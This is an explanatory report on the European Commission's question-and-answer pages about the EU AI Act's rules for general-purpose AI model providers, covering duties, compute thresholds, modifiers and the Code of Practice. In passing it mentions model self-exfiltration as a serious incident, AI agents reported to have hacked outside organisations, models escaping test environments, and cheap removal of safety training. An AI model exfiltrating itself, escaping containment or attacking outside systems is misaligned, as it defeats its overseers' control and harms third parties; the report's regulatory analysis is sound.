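# The European Commission's questions and answers on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

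## What the question-and-answer pages are and what law they explain

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI products and their uses, such as chatbots or software for hiring. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers have had duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

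Chapter V leaves much undefined, and two documents from July 2025 fill some of the gaps. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), or "the Guidelines", set out which models and companies the Commission considers subject to the rules. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, describes how providers can meet their duties. The Commission has also published five non-binding sets of questions and answers (Q&As) for readers who want a shorter explanation.

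### Models, systems and agents

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and much confusion about Chapter V comes from mixing up the two. A model is a component that becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a trained language model on a company's servers is a model, and the chat application through which people use it is a system. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list on its AI Act Service Desk website (the Service Desk FAQ), explains the difference mostly by quoting the Act and its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles.

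According to the first of the Q&As, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for models apply however the model is used. For example, the same language model might be used in a spelling checker, which the Act hardly regulates, and in a tool for screening job applicants, which can count as high-risk. The model provider's duties under Chapter V are the same in both cases. A company that builds a system on its own model has both sets of duties. If another company builds the system, the model's provider must give that company the information it needs to comply.

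AI agents are programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it, for instance by calling other software. The Act has no category for them. In October 2025 the Commission's answer was that agents "may have to comply" with the rules for systems, the rules for models, or both. By April 2026 the Commission had added a longer and firmer answer to the FAQ. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, and it typically counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The existing definitions are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for both apply. (The older answer was still in the same list, further down.)

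For AI systems, the Commission points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require developers to build safeguards into an agent. For models, the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate a model as one with systemic risk. It calls all of this preliminary and says it cannot be more precise than "typically" because people use "agent" to mean quite different things. The answer rules out the argument that agents fall outside the Act because it has no category for them. It gives less guidance on agents that combine models from several providers.

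### The duties of providers

Every provider has four duties under Article 53, unless the open-source exemption described below applies:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date;
- give companies that want to build the model into their AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
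- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the reservations by which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties both involve documentation, but for different readers. Providers give authorities the technical documentation only on request, but must give downstream companies theirs without being asked, as the Commission explains in its Q&A on the Guidelines. The documentation for downstream companies has to cover such things as intended tasks, acceptable use, technical specifications and the origin of the training data. The law and the Commission's explanation differ slightly on the role of national authorities. Under *Article 53*, as worded on the Commission's website, providers draw up the technical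 documentation for the AI Office and for national authorities. In the later Q&As, national authorities ask the AI Office to request it for them.

Technical documentation must also include the model's energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The Commission can adopt a binding measurement method, and until it does, the FAQ refers providers to a form that comes with the Code. A provider that has signed the Code but lacks the data for an estimate must record what data is missing, and the AI Office will then work out its own figure.

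Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there. According to the article's text as published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, authorities can deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

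A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, and they have four further duties under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, they must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

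Providers read the Q&As for details they could easily miss if they read only the Act, such as what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines the term for AI systems but not for models. In the FAQ, the Commission applies the definition's whole list of harmful events to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out.

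### The open-source exemption

Providers of some openly released models do not have to produce either set of documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. To qualify under Article 53(2), a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), and information on its architecture and use. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

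The Commission also reads Article 53(2) as requiring that the release be "without monetisation", though those words are not in the article. In the original 2024 version of the first Q&A, the Commission referred readers to Recitals 102 and 103 for what makes a licence free and open-source and promised to clarify the matter later. By July 2025 the condition was in the Q&A on the Guidelines, and the Service Desk FAQ repeats it. On this reading, a company that publishes its weights but charges for access to them loses the exemption.

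Even models that qualify remain subject to two duties, the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or how the provider complied with copyright law when collecting that data.

### The documents and their dates

Besides the three Q&As already mentioned, the Commission issued one on the Code and another on signing it (2025). In order of appearance:

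| Document | Date | Occasion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Q&A | November 2024, revised by March 2025 | First draft of the Code | Introduces Chapter V and the drafting of the Code |
| Q&A on the Code | July 2025 | Publication of the Code | Explains what the Code is and what happens next |
| Q&A on signing the Code | Between 10 July and 1 August 2025 | Request that existing providers sign before 1 August | Explains how to sign, and what follows for those who do not |
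| Q&A on the Guidelines | July 2025 | Publication of the Guidelines | Summarises them |
| Service Desk FAQ | By October 2025, updated since | Queries from webinars and stakeholders | Covers the whole Act, with a part on general-purpose AI models |

Sources differ on the exact date of the first Q&A. A Commission notice of 14 November 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, offers it for download together with the draft Code, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, gives 20 November. In the Q&A, the Commission wrote that the AI Office intended to provide further clarifications on five questions: what a general-purpose AI model is, when one has systemic risk, how the rules treat open-source releases, which duties apply during development, and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission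 also ruled out using the Code to define key concepts. The Guidelines addressed these open points eight months later.

The March 2025 revision, which followed the third draft of the Code, changed the examples of systemic risk as well as the dates. It removed "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale", which the 2024 version had included, and kept chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

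The pages have since been revised unevenly, so an update mark doesn't guarantee that every answer is current. The Q&A on the Code is marked as updated on 20 July 2026, and one of its answers covers a newer code on labelling AI-generated content. Yet in a copy stored in November 2026, the Commission still writes that it and the member states "will assess the adequacy" of the Code and that the AI Office is finalising the Guidelines. Both steps date from the summer of 2025, and the Commission's own page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records the positive assessment. Similarly, the Q&A on the Guidelines describes the template for the training summary as something the Commission "is developing", although the AI Office issued it in July 2025, as the law firm Clifford Chance notes in *EU AI Act* (2025).

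The Service Desk FAQ is harder to date because its answers are undated. An early 36-page printout is stamped 8/10/25. In European day-month order, this is 8 October 2025, which fits the printout's appearance online that month. The text cannot be older than August 2025, because it treats the duties of Chapter V as already applicable.

The Commission most likely added the answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, about what would change on 2 August 2026, in May or June 2026. It was not in the FAQ in April, and the Future of Life Institute reported it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), an issue that also announced a consultation open until 23 June. Among the topics listed in the newsletter and in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, by the civil society project CADE, only the enforcement answer was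 new. The others were all in the April copy, and many were in the October printout. Both sources nevertheless presented the whole FAQ as new, and in August the law firm Wilson Sonsini still called it "recently published" in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Commission updated the FAQ to match. By August 2026 the FAQ listed 2028 as the year of the Act's full roll-out, instead of 2027 as in earlier versions. The delay applies to high-risk AI systems. The Commission's online text of Article 53 marks amendments and shows none, so the four basic duties are the same as in 2024.

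### How much weight the answers carry

In November 2024, the Commission noted in the first Q&A that "only EU Courts can interpret the AI Act". In the Q&A on the Guidelines, it specifies that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively and that the Guidelines are not legally binding. The Guidelines do, however, set out the interpretation on which the Commission "will base its enforcement action", subject to an assessment of each case. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a national regulator, similarly describes the guidance in *General-purpose AI models* as non-binding but a valuable insight into how the Commission interprets the duties.

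Much of the content of the Q&As summarises the Guidelines rather than the Act itself, often with a reference to the relevant section. Where the summary and the Guidelines differ, a provider should go by the Guidelines. The answers on AI agents and on serious incidents go beyond the Guidelines and refer to the Act and the Code instead, so the Q&As are where the Commission has published its view on these points.

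A provider that follows such an answer can reasonably expect the AI Office to read the Act the same way, but a court may read it differently. The Commission can also change its interpretation, and on several points in the FAQ it expressly reserves the right to do so as the technology develops. A company that relies on an answer would be wise to keep a dated copy.

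## Which models and which companies the answers place under the rules

A company's model is the first thing that determines whether the company has duties under Chapter V and whether it has the extra duties for systemic risk. The Commission classifies models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The line for general-purpose models

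In its first Q&A, in 2024, the European Commission quoted the Act's recitals rather than setting its own threshold. Under the recitals, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The Commission set its own threshold in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model is now normally general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The consultation draft had a lower threshold, based partly on small models that universities and non-profits had trained for research. The Commission later excluded those models as unrepresentative.

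A company that goes by the recital's parameter count and one that goes by the Guidelines' compute threshold could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Of the eight unnamed models whose compute the Guidelines estimate, one has 3.8 billion parameters but took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, just under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took an estimated 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the threshold, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

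The criterion is only indicative, and there are exceptions both ways. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well. The same is true of a model that only generates songs, even though sung lyrics count as speech. In exceptional cases, a model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose because it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission wrote in the first Q&A that a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task may still be general.

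Short versions can easily omit these exceptions. The Commission's August 2025 announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles published as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, gives the criterion as an unqualified definition and mentions only language.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. A model also poses systemic risk if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

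The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The April 2026 copy of the Commission's FAQ still gives the threshold as 10^25. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, includes the new dates and prohibitions from the Digital Omnibus but no new threshold.

The Commission's examples of systemic risk have changed more than the threshold has. The March 2025 revision of the Q&A dropped discrimination and disinformation, but it cites Recital 110, as the 2024 version did, so the legal basis for the examples did not change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an announcement from just before enforcement began, partly restores what was dropped by listing harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons,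 cyber offence and loss of control. The examples don't affect which models are classified as having systemic risk, but they may affect which harms providers think they have to assess.

### How to count compute

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The Guidelines describe two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, their peak speed and their average utilisation. The architecture method works from the design of the model, and for many large language models it comes down to a simple rule:

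training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the systemic-risk threshold, and would be even if the true figure were 30% higher. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

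For this threshold, providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. They must also count the compute for generating synthetic data (training data that other models produce), unless the data is publicly accessible. Samples that the provider generates and throws away count too. They can leave out:

- model evaluations and adversarial testing;
- failed experiments from which only the staff learned something;
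- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

The compute used to generate synthetic data can bring a model up to the threshold. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model uses a private 400-billion-parameter model to generate part of its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating about 4.6 trillion tokens would add the missing 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the provider keeps one token in ten, the final dataset needs only about 460 billion synthetic tokens for the model to reach the threshold.

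The FAQ and the Guidelines differ on whether compute used to generate synthetic data also counts towards the lower threshold of 10^23. The FAQ uses "cumulative compute" for both thresholds, while the Guidelines use it only for systemic risk. For other models, the Guidelines count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data. A developer close to 10^23 should go by the Guidelines.

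### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. Since companies allocate compute before they start training, the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model acquires its general capabilities. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must still monitor their compute use.

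The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission at the planning stage. Its safety duties would begin once training had used more than 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the way through.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the expected use of tools. Before rejecting the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision so that the provider can respond.

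Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. In the FAQ, the Commission adds that it may consider evidence it receives after the notification, which helps providers who notify before training, when they have only forecasts.

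Safety measures generally do not justify removing the classification. Even if a provider has trained its model to refuse all questions about weapons, the Commission considers the underlying risk still present and treats such measures as part of the provider's duty to mitigate it. To have the classification removed, the provider would have to show that the model poses no systemic risk even without them.

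What counts as "most advanced" changes over time, so in 2026 a model just over 10^25 FLOP has a better case against being classified as posing systemic risk than it would have had in 2024. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

### Designation, and models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and include the model's capabilities, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Under Article 52, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision or later, but must give new reasons.

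The Commission has had this power since August 2025, but there is little sign that it has used it. Its enforcement announcement mentions no designated model, and the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting. The announcement also doesn't mention or link to the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. This doesn't prove that there were no designations. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

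According to the FAQ, providers of models below 10^25 FLOP that the Commission has not designated "are not expected to notify" the Commission or to comply with the safety and security obligations.

The Act itself is stricter. Article 51(1)(a) depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to evaluate with suitable tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". A model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to have these capabilities, but the article doesn't presume that models below it lack them. The duty to notify in Article 52(1) depends on the same condition. On a literal reading, a provider whose model matches the best on the market must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties even if training used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

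The Commission bases its narrower reading on two footnotes in the Guidelines. Until it adopts further benchmarks by delegated act, it recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing the threshold, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. There is a practical case for this, because without official benchmarks a provider can't easily tell whether its model has matched the most advanced ones. The second half of the FAQ answer, which also waives the safety duties, is harder to justify, because the Commission writes elsewhere in the Guidelines that a model is classified from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1), one of which is having high-impact capabilities.

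A provider below the threshold can probably rely on the answer to avoid a fine, since it would be odd for the Commission to fine a company for not sending a notification the Commission had said it did not expect. The answer gives less protection if a court has to decide whether the safety duties applied.

### Providers, and models used only inside a company

If a company commissions a model from a contractor and puts it on the market, the company is the provider rather than the contractor. A website that only hosts the model isn't a provider either. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market has no provider duties and, according to the Commission, doesn't need to check that the model complies.

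A company outside the EU can become a provider without selling there itself. If a customer builds the company's model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market. If the company has clearly excluded the EU market, the customer becomes the provider instead.

The Commission has changed its answers on models that a company uses only internally. In 2024 and again in March 2025, it wrote that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use was exempt only if it was not essential for providing a product or service to others, did not affect people's rights, and did not involve a model with systemic risk.

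In the Guidelines, the Commission lists internal use as market placement if it is essential for a product or service or affects people's rights. It no longer mentions systemic risk there or in the Q&A on the Guidelines. In the FAQ, the Commission writes that internal use counts "at least if" one of those two conditions holds, which leaves room for other cases. The 2024 answer fairly clearly covered a company that uses its most capable model only to speed up its own research. Under the later answers, whether that use is covered depends on whether the research is essential to the company's products, or on what "at least" means.

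This became a live issue in 2026. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that there may be a gap. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement, and the duties depend on that placement. (The Commission left the exclusion out when it quoted the definition in the first Q&A, but included it in the Guidelines and the FAQ.)

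The Commission had partly answered this argument in the first Q&A. It accepted that the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model is on the market, but pointed out that some duties necessarily concern the development phase of models intended for release, such as notification and the assessment of risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. The gap is therefore widest for models that developers never intend to release. Even then, the Act may cover the developer, because the Commission treats versions from the same pre-training run as one model, and an earlier version may already be on the market.

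### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies are downstream modifiers, meaning that they fine-tune models they did not make. In 2024 the Commission described the issue of when a downstream modifier itself becomes a provider as "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". It suggested that the modifier's safety duties might be limited to the modification. In March 2025 it wrote instead that these duties should apply only "in clearly specified cases", but it did not specify the cases.

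The July 2025 Guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Under the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, the number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens, already a large project, uses 2% of the compute needed to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

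The line is different for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it. It then uses a third of the relevant general threshold:

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows or can estimate the original compute | Line if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

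If a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, the threshold for a modifier who doesn't know the figure is five times lower in the first row and more than sixty times lower in the second. A modifier close to the lower threshold has good reason to ask the developer for the figure, or at least for the number of parameters and training tokens needed to estimate it.

The Guidelines and the FAQ describe the threshold for modifiers, a third of the original model's training compute, as indicative. The Q&A on the Guidelines makes it sound firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The Q&A also understates their duties by limiting them to documenting the modification. The documentation duty does cover only the modification, but a modifier that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties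 for the modified model.

Compute is also a poor measure of some of the most important changes. A modifier can remove a model's safety training with very little fine-tuning, which may considerably change the model's systemic risk. That could make the modifier a provider under the general test, even though the fine-tuning uses far less compute than the one-third criterion requires. The Commission gives no example of such a case.

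### Responses to the thresholds

According to CADE, companies argue that the rules on capability, modification, deployment context and systemic risk remain hard to interpret in practice. The compute thresholds partly address this, since a company can check a number more easily than it can judge whether a model has "significant generality".

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria. A pool of outside experts, coordinated by the Commission's in-house research centre, advised it on the matter. Their six reports include one on compute thresholds and others on categorising models (JRC, 2025).

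Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute. In the Guidelines, the Commission gives better algorithms as one reason for adjusting the threshold or adding benchmarks.

If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a developer could eventually match the leading models with less compute than that, and under the FAQ, it would not be expected to tell the Commission. The Commission would have to find and designate the model on its own, or lower the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more models that are not especially capable, and their providers would then have to contest the classification one by one.

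## What the answers say about the Code of Practice, and how companies responded

Every provider under Chapter V must be able to show that it meets its duties. The Code of Practice gives providers a ready-made way to do so, and most of the leading American and European developers have signed it. Meta has refused, and xAI has signed only one of the three chapters.

### Who wrote the Code and what it contains

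The AI Office launched the drafting in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Code, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions. In March 2025, between the second and third drafts, Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) wrote in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* that conflicting interests and growing political pressure were overshadowing the debate. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text was not published until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

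The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts 40 measures in the final version of the code. The transparency chapter centres on a form that providers use to document their models. The law firm Bristows notes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice compliance tools published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) that many of the form's fields have a recommended length of at most 400 words.

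The copyright chapter has five measures, which the French law firm UGGC Avocats summarises in *AI Act* (2025). Signatories keep a copyright policy, collect only content they can lawfully access, respect rightsholders' opt-outs, reduce the risk that the model produces infringing content, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and its commitments are much more demanding. Providers commit to assessing and reducing risks before release, monitoring the model afterwards and, in most cases, bringing in independent outside evaluators. Some commitments cover how the company is organised. Under Commitment 8, a signatory divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), gives the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing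 power, and promotes a "healthy risk culture". Companies evidently need help with this, because the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that commitment and includes a detailed checklist.

### What signatories gain and what other companies have to do

According to the European Commission's (2025) Q&A on signing, companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. Bristows reports that, under the Guidelines, the Commission may treat signing as a mitigating factor if it fines a signatory.

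A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. For example, a company that uses only its own staff to test its models for dangerous capabilities could keep doing so, but it would have to argue that its tests are adequate without the outside evaluators that the Code usually calls for.

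Companies that don't sign the code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, at any point in a model's life. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to their models.

A company can sign the code at any time by having someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, fill in a form. It can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefits only for the duties that chapter covers. A provider that has no model with systemic risk, and isn't developing one, may still sign the safety chapter if it specifies which models it will apply the measures to.

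Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. The Commission's one-sentence answer on withdrawal doesn't describe the consequences, but the AI Office would presumably treat a company that withdrew like any other non-signatory.

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Updates do not bind existing signatories automatically, since the Commission will invite them to sign the new text. In the Service Desk FAQ, the Commission says it will consider a rapid update if there is an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but this would also need the signatories' agreement. The Commission can issue guidance on the Act without their agreement, including on concepts that the Code uses. It can therefore change what it expects of signatories without reopening the Code. Signatories can discuss such matters in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

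### How the wording on legal effect changed

The Commission has described the Code's legal effect in three different ways:

| | November 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When providers can use the Code to show compliance | Once the Commission approves it by implementing act | The same, but with no presumption of conformity | Once the AI Office and the AI Board assess it as adequate |
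| Role in enforcement | The AI Office "can enforce adherence" | The AI Office "may" take adherence into account | Enforcement focuses on adherence |
| Role in setting fines | The AI Office "should" take commitments into account | The AI Office "may favourably" take them into account | The Commission may treat them as a mitigating factor |

The European Commission's first Q&A suggested that the AI Office could pursue a signatory for breaking a promise in the Code, even if the company had not broken the law. Article 89(1) of the Act hardly supports that. It allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes. The Commission's March 2025 revision is closer to Article 89(1).

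The revised answer on fines is further from the Act than the 2024 version. Article 101(1) states that the Commission "shall" take into account commitments that a provider has made in a code of practice, but the answer's wording changed from "should" in 2024 to "may" later. A signatory facing a fine could cite the article itself, though the Commission would still decide how much weight to give the commitments.

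The most important addition is that signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would require the Commission to assume that a signatory complies with the Act until the Commission could show otherwise. Article 53(4) gives this advantage to providers that follow European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, but only allows providers to "rely on" codes of practice. Some advice to companies has missed this difference. UGGC Avocats wrote in July 2025 that signing should bring a "presumption of compliance". As the law firm Metaverse Law points out, the Code itself states that adherence does not necessarily constitute evidence of compliance.

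A signatory could therefore follow every measure in the Code and still breach the Act. As long as the Commission considers the Code adequate, it would have trouble justifying a fine against such a company. But a court could read the Act more strictly than the Commission.

The July 2025 answers also changed what must happen before companies can rely on the Code. Article 56(6) provides for an assessment of the Code's adequacy and a separate, optional implementing act that gives the Code general validity across the EU. Both early versions of the Q&A tied the Code's effect to the implementing act, but under the signing Q&A the assessment is enough. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025. The Commission's page on the Code mentions no implementing act.

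### Which companies signed

The French company Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code, and OpenAI was the second, on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European companies had recently asked for a two-year delay of the Act, but the Commission refused.

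OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the current version. It also asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. The Commission had written in the first Q&A that the Code should allow small companies simplified ways to comply, at least with the duties that apply to all providers.

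Later in July, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, and supported it more warmly than OpenAI had. It asked for flexibility, because the industry is still working out how best to assess the risks that the Code covers. Both companies said they already had similar practices. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework and the reports it publishes on new models, and Anthropic said the Code's safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Signing the safety chapter probably meant less new work for them than for a developer without such policies.

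Google had more reservations. It warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Europe could fall behind in AI if the rules strayed from the EU's existing copyright law, delayed approvals or forced companies to reveal trade secrets. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Amazon and Microsoft were also among the first 26 or so signatories, which the Commission announced on 1 August.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach. xAI avoided the Code's copyright and transparency measures, but it still has the underlying duties. For example, it needs a copyright policy and has to convince the AI Office that the policy is adequate.

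Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code at all, Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He didn't specify which measures he meant in the statement, which UGGC Avocats reproduces. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act.

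In July 2026, Meta signed the separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, five days before the corresponding duties took effect (PPC Land, 2026). The European Commission lists it among the prominent signatories. Meta therefore seems to object to the contents of the Code for general-purpose models rather than to voluntary codes in general.

The list of signatories has shrunk. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gave the total as 29 in February 2026, and in April the European Commission listed 28 companies plus xAI. By 1 August, the day before enforcement began, the Commission's list was down to 21 plus xAI, and it was the same in September. Eight names were no longer on it, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new.

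All eight were little-known organisations, such as Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, and the Commission's page gives no reason for their removal. They may have withdrawn as enforcement approached, or realised that they did not provide a general-purpose model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, were still absent.

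The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the safety chapter, because most of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, and the chapter is optional for them. The European Commission lists only xAI as a partial signatory.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

The Commission rejects the charge that the Code goes too far. In the Q&A on the Code, it writes that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. This is legally correct, because no company has to sign and only the Act can make a provider liable to a fine.

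The claim is less convincing as a description of the Code's content. In the first Q&A, the Commission expected that the Code might include commitments to report "additional information" and to involve third parties throughout a model's life, as far as effective compliance required it. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't prescribe who in the company should do this. In the FAQ, the Commission even writes that the Act "does not require any particular internal governance", although that answer seems to be mainly about AI systems. Commitment 8 of the Code goes further and prescribes a division into four responsibilities. The Commission could reply that a company can hardly manage a risk if nobody is responsible for it.

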